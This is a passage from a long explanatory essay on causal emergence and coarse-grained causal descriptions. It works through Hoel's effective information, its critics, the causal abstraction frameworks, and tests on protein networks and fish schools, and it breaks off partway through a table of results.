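The mathematics of this comparison is correct, but it weakens Hoel's claim that the map can be better than the territory. A channel's capacity depends on its transition table, which here is the microscopic one. The eight-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, which a sender can reach by using state 8 half the time and state 1 the other half, without grouping any states. A coarse description may use more of this capacity than an even spread over the micro-states does, but Hoel accepts that it can't exceed it.

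### Do agents emerge from atoms?

Hoel applied the theory to agents in his essay "Agent Above, Atom Below". A reader on the FQXi forum quotes his conclusion that describing an agent by its atoms will "always be a failure of causal model fitting". One of his reasons is that living things keep replacing their material while pursuing the same goals. In replies on the forum, he explained that a causal relationship between particles may break down immediately, while one at a higher scale remains stable.

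Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) reports an example about predicting what a man will be doing at midnight. If you knew the exact state of his atoms at midday, you would have no idea what state they would be in twelve hours later. But with a psychological or physiological description of him, you could easily predict that he would be asleep.

The first prediction is about the exact arrangement of his atoms, and the second is only about whether he is asleep. A calculation of where his atoms will be would also show that he is asleep. People can't do that calculation, but Laplace's intellect could.

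The magazine's other example has two groups of ten neurons. When six neurons in the first group fire, about six in the second group also fire, but which six is nearly random. The rule "six leads to six" is much more reliable than any rule about individual neurons. But anyone who knows which six fired also knows that six fired, so they can make the same prediction from the detailed description.

Physicists often object that noise is just whatever a model leaves out, which is a serious problem for the claim about atoms. If every micro-state has exactly one successor and no two micro-states share a successor, the micro-description is perfectly effective and also has the most states, so no grouping can have higher effective information (EI). Classical mechanics has this form for a closed system, because each exact state has one future and one past. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence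 is widespread across measures of causation*, agree that causal strength is greatest at the microscale in deterministic, reversible systems.

Hoel replied on the forum that real systems are open. A cosmic ray can hit a cell, for example, so the cell's present state doesn't determine its next one. This is true, but the noise comes from drawing the system's boundary at the edge of the cell, and a micro-description that included the rays would have less of it. Hoel regards it as an open question whether physics at the smallest scale has any real noise or degeneracy.

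He also suggested on the FQXi forum that neurons, unlike elementary particles, correct errors. That is a plausible reason to study neurons rather than particles. But nobody could write out the transition table for the 10²⁸ or so particles in a person and her surroundings, so the claim that agents have a higher EI than their atoms remains a conjecture.

### One experiment or two?

Aaronson accepts that high-level causes exist. For example, he says he scratched his nose because it itched, and he thinks any reductionist can agree. He denies only that Hoel's numbers are evidence against reductionism. The conversion announced in the title of his post is a joke about politics.

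If Ann gives each of the eight states a probability of 1/8, group A has a probability of 7/8 and B has 1/8. Hoel doesn't use these inherited probabilities for the coarse description. He gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each. If we keep 7/8 and 1/8, Bob still learns which group Ann chose, but he learns less from it because he could usually have guessed. The amount is

7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.544 bits

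This is the same as the figure for the micro-description. Aaronson concludes that the gain is only "a normalization issue", because it comes from changing the probabilities of the inputs.

We can also do the reverse and give the micro-states the probabilities that Hoel uses for the groups.

| How Ann chooses the state | Bob's information, micro-description | Bob's information, two-state description |
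|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight states with probability 1/8 | 0.544 bits | 0.544 bits |
| State 8 with probability 1/2, each other state with probability 1/14 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions are equally informative about either experiment. Hoel gets causal emergence by comparing the micro figure from the first experiment with the macro figure from the second. In any single experiment, a coarse description can be at most as informative as the micro-description, because anyone who knows the micro-state can work out the macro-state.

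In his newsletter, Hoel objects that Aaronson's proposal would make the strength of a high-level cause depend on irrelevant facts. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to count the arrangements of atoms that make up "up" and "down". Scientists instead set the switch up half the time and down half the time, just as they assign half the patients in a trial to each treatment. Hoel also thinks it would be wrong to choose the micro-states' probabilities to suit the high-level states they make up, because this treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale.

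The first part of this reply is convincing, and it gives a good reason to use equal probabilities when measuring the effect of the switch. But it doesn't justify comparing the result with a different experiment on the atoms. Suppose a physicist recorded every atom while somebody set the switch to up and down equally often. The physicist would be describing the same experiment in more detail, and would know at least as much about what the bulb would do. An experimenter can also choose micro-states with unequal probabilities.

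Aaronson read an earlier response by Hoel and stood by his objection. Hoel thinks a stronger criticism would be that another measure of causation might be better than effective information (EI) and might not show emergence. He concedes that nobody has proved that EI is the only correct measure.

### A dozen other measures

Comolatti and Hoel tried to answer that criticism by testing over a dozen measures of causation from fields including philosophy, psychology and statistics. They found that nearly all combine *sufficiency* and *necessity*. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect when the cause is present, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. For example, the philosopher Ellery Eells measured causal strength by how much the cause raises the probability of the effect, which equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. The computer scientist Judea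 Pearl later arrived at the same formula.

The measures were applied to a system of sixteen states in two groups of eight. At every step the system jumps from one group to the other. The tests varied how random the jumps were and how often different states led to the same next state. The coarse description treats each group as a single state, so the system alternates between "on" and "off". Every measure was higher for the coarse description than for the sixteen-state one in at least some conditions.

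The coarse law is perfectly reliable by design, however noisy the micro-states are, and all the measures penalise noise, so it is less surprising that they score the coarse description higher. Researchers devised the measures independently, but nearly all of them use sufficiency and necessity, so their agreement isn't a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

The original eight-state system illustrates how these measures work. Suppose the system is in state 1, and we want to know why it will be in group A at the next step. Being in state 1 guarantees this, but if the system had been in one of the other seven states, chosen at random, the probability would still have been 6/7. By Eells's measure, state 1 therefore has a strength of 1 − 6/7 = 1/7. Being in A has a strength of 1, because the system is certain to stay in A if it starts there and certain to stay outside A if it starts outside.

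This is a numerical version of List and Menzies's argument about the monkey's intention. The numbers also depend on the alternatives considered, as Franklin-Hall's example of scarlet and cyan did. If the only alternative to state 1 is state 8, state 1 also has a strength of 1.

Comolatti and Hoel recommend considering only alternatives close to what actually happened when measuring causal strength. If your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, you blame your friend and not the Queen of England, who could also have watered it. Giving equal weight to everyone who could have watered the plant would make your friend seem almost irrelevant. Comolatti and Hoel also tried weighting all alternatives equally and weighting them by how often the system visits each state when left alone.

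Emergence disappeared in one case, when the overall EI was calculated with those natural frequencies. Each group's frequency is then the sum of its members' frequencies, as Aaronson wanted. Comolatti and Hoel reply that the resulting quantity, mutual information, isn't usually considered a measure of causation. With natural frequencies, a switch would have less power over a bulb if the people in the house rarely used it. Comolatti and Hoel add that individual transitions still show emergence.

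Both replies are fair if the aim is to measure causal strength. But the exception is the only case that counts all the information in both descriptions of a single process, so it is the most relevant to whether the coarse description contains anything the detailed one lacks.

### A share for every scale

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaced effective information (EI) with a score he calls CP, for "causal primitives". CP is determinism minus degeneracy, which is EI without the factor log₂ n and was previously called effectiveness. He also gives a second version of CP that uses sufficiency and necessity.

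One reason for the change is that EI misses some cases that the theory ought to include. Suppose we unplug the heater in the toy room. Collisions then make each of the four cold states equally likely to lead to any cold state, and each warm state equally likely to lead to any warm state. The micro-description and the description in terms of "cold" and "warm" both have an EI of 1 bit. Under the old theory, there is therefore no causal emergence, although temperature is a standard example of a good coarse variable. The new score is 1/3 for the micro-states and 1 for "cold" and "warm". Hoel demonstrates the problem with a system that has the same structure. His first example showed emergence under the old theory partly because its two groups were so unequal in size.

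The other main change is that Hoel no longer selects a single best scale. He starts with the micro-description and merges a few states at a time until he reaches a coarse one, crediting each step with the amount it adds to the score. In the original example, we can merge states 1 and 2, then add state 3 to the group, and so on.

| Number of states left | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
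| CP | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Gain from this step | – | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The last step contributes more than half of the total gain of 0.82. Hoel calls a system *top-heavy* if most of the gain comes from the coarsest descriptions, as it does here, and *bottom-heavy* if it comes from descriptions close to the microscale. Other systems gain most from intermediate scales. He uses a quantity called *emergent complexity* to measure how evenly the gains are spread. It was 1.67 bits for a top-heavy system and 2.07 bits for a similar one with more structure at intermediate scales.

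A path merges states in a partly arbitrary order. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, avoid this by considering every possible grouping of states. They measure each grouping's contribution as the amount by which its score exceeds the best score of any finer grouping that can be merged into it. In a system of five states, only five of the 52 possible groupings made a positive contribution. The largest came from the grouping most people would probably choose: one state that the system only leaves, two that it cycles between, and two in which it gets stuck.

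The method is less selective in the original example. There are 876 ways to group some or all of states 1 to 7 while leaving state 8 alone, and all of them make a positive contribution. That is about a fifth of the 4,140 possible descriptions, although only one of them is worth using. Jansma and Hoel allow for this in their measure of complexity, which is lower for systems whose contributions at each level are all alike. But a positive contribution evidently isn't enough to show that a description is worth using.

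Jansma and Hoel also designed systems to have particular kinds of emergence. They grew networks of 40 states in which new states tended to link to those that already had many links. As this tendency grew stronger, the networks went from bottom-heavy to top-heavy. Complexity peaked in between, near the point that produces scale-free networks. They also built seven-state systems from cycles, in which only one coarse description out of hundreds added anything. Cycles work well for this because merging some of a cycle's states simplifies nothing, while merging all of them leaves a single state that always leads back to itself. Jansma and Hoel hope such methods will help engineers design brain implants that preserve the causal role of a person's psychology, though they have so far worked only with small artificial systems.

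### Which objections the new version meets

The new theory deals better with Kim's exclusion argument. Under EI, the scale with the highest score seemed to exclude all the others, including the microscale. Under the new theory, the micro-description accounts for its own share of the causal strength, 0.18 in the example, and coarser descriptions add to it.

Hoel also says, correctly, that emergence no longer depends on giving every state an equal probability. If A and B keep their inherited probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8, the coarse description scores 0.544 and the micro-description still scores only 0.18. But both descriptions carry 0.544 bits of information about the next state. The scores differ because the theory divides this by the most that a description of that size could carry, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two.

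So the new score measures what fraction of a description's detail makes a difference to what comes next, rather than how much the description reveals about what comes next. Aaronson's objection no longer applies, but a higher score also no longer supports the claim that the coarse description is more informative. And if the microscale is deterministic and no two states share a successor, it already scores 1, so higher scales still can't improve on it.

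Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee also question what it means to intervene on a group whose members behave differently. Hoel averages over the members. In 2025 he checked that each coarse description matched the behaviour of the micro-states over several steps and discarded those that didn't. Jansma and Hoel dropped this check because it made little difference to their results. Anyone making predictions should restore it, because a description can score highly for one step and still be wrong about later ones.

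### A simulated agent with 72 gates

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, compared causal strength at different scales in a very simple agent. The agent has two sensors, three internal elements called A, B and C, and two motors. In its simulated world, blocks fall diagonally, one at a time. It must catch blocks that are three or six units wide and avoid those that are four or five wide, and it succeeds 97.7 percent of the time.

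Each internal element and each motor is a "black box" made of 10 to 17 logic gates. Together, the gates and sensors make 72 micro-elements. The coarse description includes only each box's output, sampled once every four steps.

They used *integrated information* (Φ), a measure from Tononi's theory of consciousness. To calculate it, they worked out how the elements of a system constrain one another's past and future states, then found the division into two parts that disrupts those constraints least. Φ is the size of that disruption, so it is zero if the two parts are independent. One can use Φ to measure how integrated a system is without accepting the theory of consciousness.

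Φ was 0.032 for the 43 gates that make up A, B and C, and 0.213 when the same part of the agent was described as three elements. The least damaging cut was through the same wire in both cases. At the level of gates, the cut affected only the two gates that the wire connects, but at the coarse level it also disturbed relationships between the elements. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the coarse system is more autonomous than the set of gates.

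They also looked for the cause of a movement to the left, which happens when the first motor is on and the second is off. At the level of gates, they found a cause for each motor's state but none for the combination, because the final gates of the two motors share no inputs. At the coarse level, they found a joint cause in the states of one sensor and two internal elements. Unlike the separate causes, it explained why the two motor states occurred together.

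However, one step of the coarse description takes as long as four steps of the gates. Both motors receive signals from the same internal elements, so part of the difference may come from looking further back in time. Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes back through the gates and found that the outputs of the boxes were especially important about every four steps. The detailed description therefore contained evidence of the coarse structure, much as Dennett's Martians could find the stock market by brute force.

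The agent's designers built the gates to reproduce an existing seven-element network, so it isn't surprising that the seven-element description works well. There were also too many possible groupings to try them all, so some smaller set of gates, or some intermediate scale, might have a higher Φ than the one they reported.

### Is a stronger cause a more useful one?

The simulated agent shows that the description with greater causal strength is not always the more useful one. Both descriptions predict the agent's movements perfectly, but the coarse one needs one update of seven elements, while the detailed one needs four updates of 72. Anyone predicting the agent would therefore choose the coarse description, whatever its Φ. An engineer repairing a broken gate would need the detailed description, even though its Φ is lower.

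The philosopher Joe Dewhurst compares causal emergence to Dennett's real patterns. In both cases, ignoring some noise gives a better description by a standard that doesn't depend on the observer, but the underlying physics stays the same. His criticism, as Comolatti and Hoel summarise it, is that EI may measure only "explanatory" causation. This seems right, because Hoel himself accepts that the micro-states fix everything about the macro-states, and nothing in his scores shows that "cold" does anything to a heater that the three molecules do not.

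The new score measures a kind of efficiency that matters to people with limited time and instruments. In the unplugged toy room, someone who measures every molecule gathers 3 bits of information, but only 1 bit helps to predict the next state. Someone with a thermometer gathers 1 bit, and all of it helps. A Martian who can measure molecules without effort gains nothing from this efficiency.

Comolatti and Hoel say that emergent descriptions are also more useful for intervening on a system. In the eight-state example, someone who wants to keep the system in group A can put it in any of states 1 to 7. The coarse description gives the same control with fewer options to consider.

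But the scores don't depend on what anyone wants to predict or control. Suppose the eight states belong to a machine that catches fire in state 3. The two-state description has a perfect score, but it can't express the danger. The micro-description has a low score, but an operator can use it to work out that a machine in group A has a one in seven chance of catching fire at the next step, which is a good reason to switch the machine off.

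The new score also gives the same value to a reliable light switch and a reliable dial with 256 settings, although the dial is more useful for adjusting the brightness of a room. EI does better here because it takes the number of settings into account. Hoel suggests that people who need a single scale could bring the size of the description back into the calculation, but they would then have to decide how much they value the extra detail.

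A description's EI can even rise when it covers fewer situations. In another of Hoel's examples, a system has eight states. From six of them it moves to any of the eight at random, and in the other two it stays where it is. The full description has an EI of 0.63 bits. Leaving out the six random states raises the EI to 1 bit, which Hoel also counts as causal emergence. Leaving them out is sensible if the system never enters them. If it often does, the higher-scoring model is no help most of the time.

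These measures would be most useful to someone who had already decided which outcomes matter. For example, the machine's operator could require every grouping to keep state 3 separate, then use the scores to find out which of the remaining distinctions are worth measuring.

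## When intervening on a coarse variable has a definite effect

A doctor might try to lower a patient's risk of heart disease by changing the patient's total cholesterol, which combines two main kinds, low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL). In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. They give each kind two levels and call the total "medium" if exactly one is high. For comparison, they also give risks for a case in which only the total matters.

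| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk if the kinds have opposite effects | Risk if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the kinds have opposite effects, setting the total to medium gives a risk of either 10 or 80 percent, depending on which kind is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. They think the doctor should report the whole range, say "can't tell", or estimate how likely each mix is. A randomised trial of one diet would give a single figure, which wouldn't show that another diet with the same total might have the opposite effect.

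Observing people without intervening doesn't help either. In the imaginary population, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other. So about 61 percent of those with a medium total have heart disease, which is the wrong forecast for both diets.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, think this sort of ambiguity explains why real experiments on total cholesterol gave conflicting results. (This is not the Rubenstein who surveyed proportionality.) Spirtes and Scheines offered their example as hypothetical, and the actual biology is more complicated.

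### The same-effect condition

If only the total matters, the doctor can ignore the mix. In general, an intervention on a group of micro-states has a definite effect if all of them have the same effect on the outcome of interest:

P(y | do(x₁)) = P(y | do(x₂)) for every outcome y and any two micro-states x₁ and x₂ in the same group.

Here do(x) means putting the system into state x by intervention. To allow for some error, we can let the two sides differ by up to a chosen amount ε. When only the total matters, both of the medium group's risks are 0.3, so it passes with no error. When the kinds have opposite effects, its risks differ by 0.7, so it fails for any ε below 0.7.

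This is the probabilistic version of Woodward's requirement that all realizers of a coarse variable have the same effect. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for cellular automata is the special case in which the outcome is the system's next coarse state.

Intervening on a coarse variable can have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another. Spirtes and Scheines include a second disease, which affects 90 percent of people with high HDL and 20 percent of people with low HDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium has no definite effect on that disease, because a medium total can include either high or low HDL. This is true even if heart disease depends only on the total.

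### Eberhardt and Lee's criticism of Hoel

Hoel's effective information (EI) doesn't require the same-effect condition, because he averages over a group's members, weighting each equally. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that this only hides the ambiguity. Averaging treats every diet that produces a medium total cholesterol as if it raised HDL in half the patients and LDL in the other half. If one member of a group kills an animal and another leaves it alive, the average is a state between dead and alive, which neither member produces.

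In the published reviews of the paper, one referee explains why this is worse than ordinary averaging. Patients often respond differently to the same drug, and researchers can safely average over these differences in a trial. But if a treatment comes in several versions, its effect depends on how someone carries it out. Another referee partly defends Hoel, arguing that merging causes with opposite effects should lower their causal power, so his method wouldn't merge them. This is right for the cholesterol example, where merging the two medium states would cut the EI of cholesterol on heart disease from 0.21 bits to 0.01.

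Eberhardt and Lee therefore looked for less extreme cases that the method does merge. One has three states:

| Present state | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effective information is 0.6787 bits for the three states and 0.6788 if we merge states 1 and 2, so Hoel's method merges them. But the system can never leave state 3, and is twice as likely to enter it from state 1 as from state 2. Anyone trying to avoid state 3 would want to keep states 1 and 2 separate.

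Suppose we change the first row to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. States 1 and 2 now carry the same risk of state 3, so they meet the same-effect condition for that outcome. But the EI is now slightly higher if we keep them separate (0.761 bits against 0.758), so the method separates them, even though it merged them when their risks differed.

Eberhardt and Lee's other criticism is that Hoel's results depend on the order of two operations. *Abstraction* here means choosing the grouping with the highest EI. *Marginalization* means leaving out intermediate steps, for example by recording a system every two seconds instead of every second. They argue that the order shouldn't matter, and give a system in which it does:

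| Present state | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

1. If we abstract first, the EI is highest when we merge states 1 and 2. Running the merged description for two steps gives a two-state table.
2. If we marginalize first, we work out the three-state table for two steps. Its EI is 0.0524 bits, against 0.0488 for the merged version, so the method now keeps all three states.

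Whether the system shows causal emergence therefore depends on how often somebody measures it. Eberhardt and Lee report that most transition tables have this problem.

States 1 and 2 each have a 0.5 chance of leading to state 3 after one step and a 0.25 chance after two, so the merged description gives the exact probability of state 3 at either rate. Its score changes between the two rates, but it meets the same-effect condition at both.

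Hoel had anticipated part of this criticism in 2017. He answered the charge that the experimenter imposes the probabilities on the system by arguing that they reveal "a causal structure that already exists", and that nature may sometimes drive a system with similar probabilities. Eberhardt and Lee reply that he has then measured only *potential* emergence, and that whether a system ever realises it is an empirical question. Hoel's later check that coarse descriptions stay accurate over several steps could catch groupings like the one in the first table, but it wouldn't help with the second, where the merged description was accurate all along.

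### Building variables from their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed *causal feature learning* to construct coarse variables from the same-effect condition. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* describes a typical use, finding out what in a camera image makes a self-driving car stop. The micro-states are possible images, described pixel by pixel. The method puts two images in the same group if and only if showing the car either one has the same effect. One group might turn out to be the images with a red traffic light, even if nobody had told the program about traffic lights.

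In the cholesterol example with opposite effects, the four risks all differ, so the exact method merges nothing. If we tolerate a difference of 0.1 in risk, the method merges the state where HDL and LDL are both low with the state where both are high. This leaves three values: mostly HDL, mostly LDL and balanced. So the useful coarse variable is closer to the difference between HDL and LDL than to their total.

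Eberhardt and Lee recommend choosing the groupings of causes and outcomes separately, whereas Hoel uses one grouping for both. For example, a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether a penalty will go left or right can group together many kicks that someone predicting the exact spot would have to distinguish. One system can therefore have good causal descriptions at several scales, depending on how finely people need to distinguish its outcomes.

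The paper on determinate effects connects this method to proportionality, because the method picks the coarsest variable with definite effects. It also answers Franklin-Hall's question of why "red or not red" is a better variable for Sophie the pigeon than "scarlet or cyan". If "red or not red" has a definite effect on her pecking, so does "scarlet or cyan". The reverse doesn't follow, because a claim about scarlet and cyan leaves open what she does when she sees crimson, so the coarser claim is more informative. Which variable is better depends on the possibilities we consider. If they include tickling Sophie, the paper accepts "red or tickled" as the better variable.

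Causal feature learning requires estimating what each micro-state would cause, so its users can start from pixels, or perhaps neurons, but not particles.

### Models with many variables

An agent's behaviour usually depends on several variables that affect each other, such as a want, a belief and an intention. Rubenstein and colleagues extended the idea to whole causal models. They use one map, τ, from detailed states to coarse states, and another, ω, from detailed interventions to coarse ones. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

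τ(P_detailed given do(i)) = P_coarse given do(ω(i)).

Intervening in the detailed model and then coarse-graining must give the same probabilities as making the matching intervention in the coarse model. The matching must also preserve how interventions build on one another. For example, removing two light bulbs builds on removing one, so the coarse counterpart of removing both must build on the counterpart of removing one.

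Intervening on an average provably has a definite effect in a simple linear model if every micro-cause has the same total effect. Total cholesterol would meet this condition if a unit of HDL changed the risk of heart disease by as much as a unit of LDL, and in the same direction.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that this definition is too permissive. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp, and experimenters can set the switch. In another, the switch and lamp are unconnected, but experimenters always set both to "on" or both to "off". If we match "set the switch to on" with "set both to on", each model is an exact transformation of the other, although the switch affects the lamp in only one of them. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives similar cases, in which the coarse variables have no sensible causal interpretation.

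Beckers and Halpern let the map from detailed states to coarse states determine which interventions on the detailed model correspond to interventions on the coarse one. They also require the coarse model to be right under every set of background conditions, not just for one convenient choice of probabilities. One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, who see some combination of two advertisements. The coarse model records how many people in each group vote yes and which side wins. Fixing the votes of a whole group has a counterpart in this model, but forcing only voter 3 to vote yes doesn't, because it leaves her group's total undetermined.

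They call an abstraction *strong* if every intervention on the coarse variables has a detailed counterpart, and *constructive* if each coarse variable also has its own separate set of detailed variables. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), they conjecture, in essence, that every strong abstraction is constructive.

These definitions may be too strict for beliefs and desires. The strength of the thirsty woman's desire might be the sum of two brain cells' activity, and the strength of her belief that the tap works might be the difference. Fixing one cell's activity then determines neither the desire nor the belief, and fixing both cells' activity determines both. Since no choice of cells to fix sets the desire alone, the abstraction isn't strong. Yet a neuroscientist could strengthen the desire without changing the belief by raising both cells' activity equally. The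 abstraction may fail the test only because single cells were the wrong variables to start from.

### Software in the natural world

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when people can predict and control a process over time without consulting the level below. Their model is a computer program. When it runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors.

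A coarse process has *informational closure* if knowing the full micro-history never improves on the best predictions made from the process's own history. For a system with states a, b and c in which we merge a and b, this requires p(c | a) = p(c | b), which is the same-effect condition again.

*Causal closure* means that the coarse history shows every difference in the micro-history that matters to the coarse future. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent, so someone who can predict a process as well as possible without the micro-details can also control it without them. This holds only if the micro-description includes everything relevant, because otherwise the apparent causes might be only correlates.

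One example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule may move to the other chamber. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the chance of choosing one from the left is 3/4, whichever 30 they are. So the number on the left is all anyone needs to predict later numbers.

A *Hopfield network*, a simple model of memory, is closer to a mind. Its neurons tend to settle into one of several stored patterns. Each neuron's next state depends on the others only through how closely the whole network resembles each pattern. If a thousand neurons store five patterns, the five measures of resemblance predict their own next values as well as the states of all thousand neurons would. Real neurons may not interact this simply.

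When closure fails, the coarse description can need more memory than the detailed one. Rosas and colleagues describe a three-state system in which the present state is enough for the best prediction. If we merge two of the states, the best prediction from the coarse history depends on how long the system has been in the merged group.

They also define *computational closure*. If we treat two histories of a process as the same whenever they lead to the same forecast, we get the simplest machine that predicts the process as well as possible. A coarse process is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-graining of the micro-process's machine. When the coarse state depends only on the present micro-state, causal closure implies computational closure. The reverse isn't true, so a coarse process can carry out part of the system's computation even though micro-level details would improve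 our predictions of it.

Closure alone doesn't make a description useful. Pure noise is informationally closed, because no history helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues' method identifies such cases as trivial, but they say it is hard to apply to data from large systems. A review, *Emergence* (2025), defines emergence as novelty and expresses doubt that closure has much to do with it. That isn't an objection for someone who only wants to predict or control a system.

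### What would break "she wants a drink"

"She wants a drink" groups together many states of the woman's brain and body. Here are four kinds, with invented probabilities for two outcomes.

| Realizer | Fills a glass at the tap within ten minutes | Wants another drink within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty from salty crisps | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Thirsty from a hot room | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Thirsty from untreated diabetes | 0.92 | 0.85 |
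| Wants a coffee from the café | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Her flatmate, who wants to know whether she will use the tap and can accept differences of 0.05, can group the three kinds of thirst but has to keep the wish for coffee separate. Her doctor cares about the second outcome, so the doctor has to keep the diabetes separate. Neither needs to know which neurons are firing, unless that changes the probabilities.

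These figures assume that she believes the tap works. If the model treats that belief as a separate variable, the same thirst can lead to different actions and the description still holds. Problems arise when an intervention changes both her thirst and her belief. For example, a rumour that the water is contaminated might make her anxious and give her a dry mouth, but it wouldn't send her to the tap. Heating the room could also mislead an experimenter, if she opens a window because of the heat rather than her thirst.

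*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) counts a coarse model as an approximate abstraction if its distance from the detailed model, by a chosen measure, is never more than α. If the measure is the difference in the probability of using the tap and α is 0.05, the flatmate's forecast of that probability is off by at most 0.05 for any mix of the three kinds of thirst.

A single bizarre brain state that made the woman thirsty and also paralysed her legs would break this limit. If we ignored exceptions that ordinary causes of thirst almost never produce, the forecast would be reliable only for ordinary interventions. A neuroscientist with electrodes might produce the exceptional state.

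Tolerating error also means there may be no single best grouping. If three realizers lead to the tap with probabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, a limit of 0.05 lets us group the middle one with either of the others, but not all three together. Errors can also build up, so a model whose probabilities are off by up to 0.05 at each step could be off by as much as 0.5 after ten. A description that reliably predicts a trip to the kitchen may therefore predict the woman's whole afternoon poorly. To replace the invented figures with real ones, researchers would have to make people thirsty in several ways and compare what they did next.

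## Tests on cells, brains and trained neural networks

Researchers who study real systems have mostly recorded what proteins, fish or neurons do and calculated whether a coarse description scores higher than a detailed one. That is an easier question than whether every kind of thirst leads a person to the tap. Trained neural networks allow stricter tests, because an experimenter can read and change every number inside them.

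### Protein maps from 1,800 species

Brennan Klein, Hoel and colleagues applied effective information to maps of which proteins bind to each other, covering more than 1,800 species and over eight million interactions. Effective information is Hoel's measure of how much a system's next state reveals about its present state when the present state is set at random. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recount in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that coarse versions of these networks had less noise and less degeneracy than the detailed ones. The effect was stronger in organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as plants and animals, than in bacteria. It remained when Klein's team changed the strengths they assigned to the interactions.

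A map of which proteins bind to each other doesn't show how a cell changes over time, so Klein's team had to add dynamics by imagining a walker that starts at a random protein and steps to one of its partners at random. Suppose a hub protein binds to four others, which bind only to the hub. Someone who sees the walker arrive at the hub can't tell which of the four it came from, and the effective information is 0.72 bits. If we group the four together, the walker alternates between two states, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

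This is correct for the walker, but nothing in a cell moves like that. A protein can bind several partners at once, and binding may activate one partner and block another. The result shows that many proteins occupy similar places in the map, but not that a biologist using the groups would better predict how a cell responds to a drug. Testing that would require disabling proteins in real cells and checking whether forecasts based on the groups are more accurate than forecasts based on individual proteins.

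### The whole minus the parts

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). They asked whether a system's parts, taken together, carry information about its future that no single part carries.

Suppose two coins turn over at random times, but always together, so whether they match never changes. Looking at one coin doesn't help predict whether they will match at the next step, but looking at both settles it. Information that only a combination of parts provides is called *synergistic*. It is *redundant* if every part provides it, and *unique* if only one does. Rosas and Mediano's team defined causal emergence as synergistic information about the future, so researchers can test whether a system has it without first choosing a coarse-graining.

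Measuring the synergy directly is difficult, because the number of ways in which parts can share information grows extremely fast with the number of parts. The practical test therefore uses a macro-variable, V:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − the sum of I(part now; V next) over all the parts

Here I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. If V is whether the coins match, Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. A positive Ψ establishes emergence in this sense, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. As Yuan and colleagues point out, someone has to choose the macro-variable before applying the test, whereas the definition doesn't require that choice.

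There are two related tests. *Downward causation* means that V predicts what some part will do in a way that the individual parts don't. *Causal decoupling* means that V predicts its own future but not that of any part. The coins are decoupled, because knowing that they match doesn't help predict whether the first will show heads.

In all these names, "causal" means "predictive", as Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024) say in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*. They consider the framework entirely compatible with reductionism. Someone who sees both coins can predict the match perfectly without having heard of V. Ψ, like Hoel's scores, does not imply that the higher level has any power that the parts together lack.

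### Ten fish in a tank

When parts share information, Ψ subtracts it once for each part, a flaw that matters for animals that move together. Suppose ten fish always swim identically, and each one's movement reveals 1 bit about the school's next movement. The school's own movement reveals the same bit, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the excess back in stages. For n parts that all share an amount of information R, the first correction is

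Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) × R

The identical fish now score −9 + 9 × 1 = 0, which is correct because any one of them gives the same information as the whole school. Later stages deal with information that smaller groups share.

Sas and colleagues tried this on simulated flocks of ten "boids", which steer towards the group, line up with their neighbours and avoid collisions. They ran 20 simulations at each of three strengths of avoidance. They also used videos of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, with 10,000 frames per school. The macro-variable was always the group's centre of mass.

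| Group | Ψ without correction | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance (rigid circling) | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, some avoidance (a lifelike flock) | 0.63 | 0.78 |
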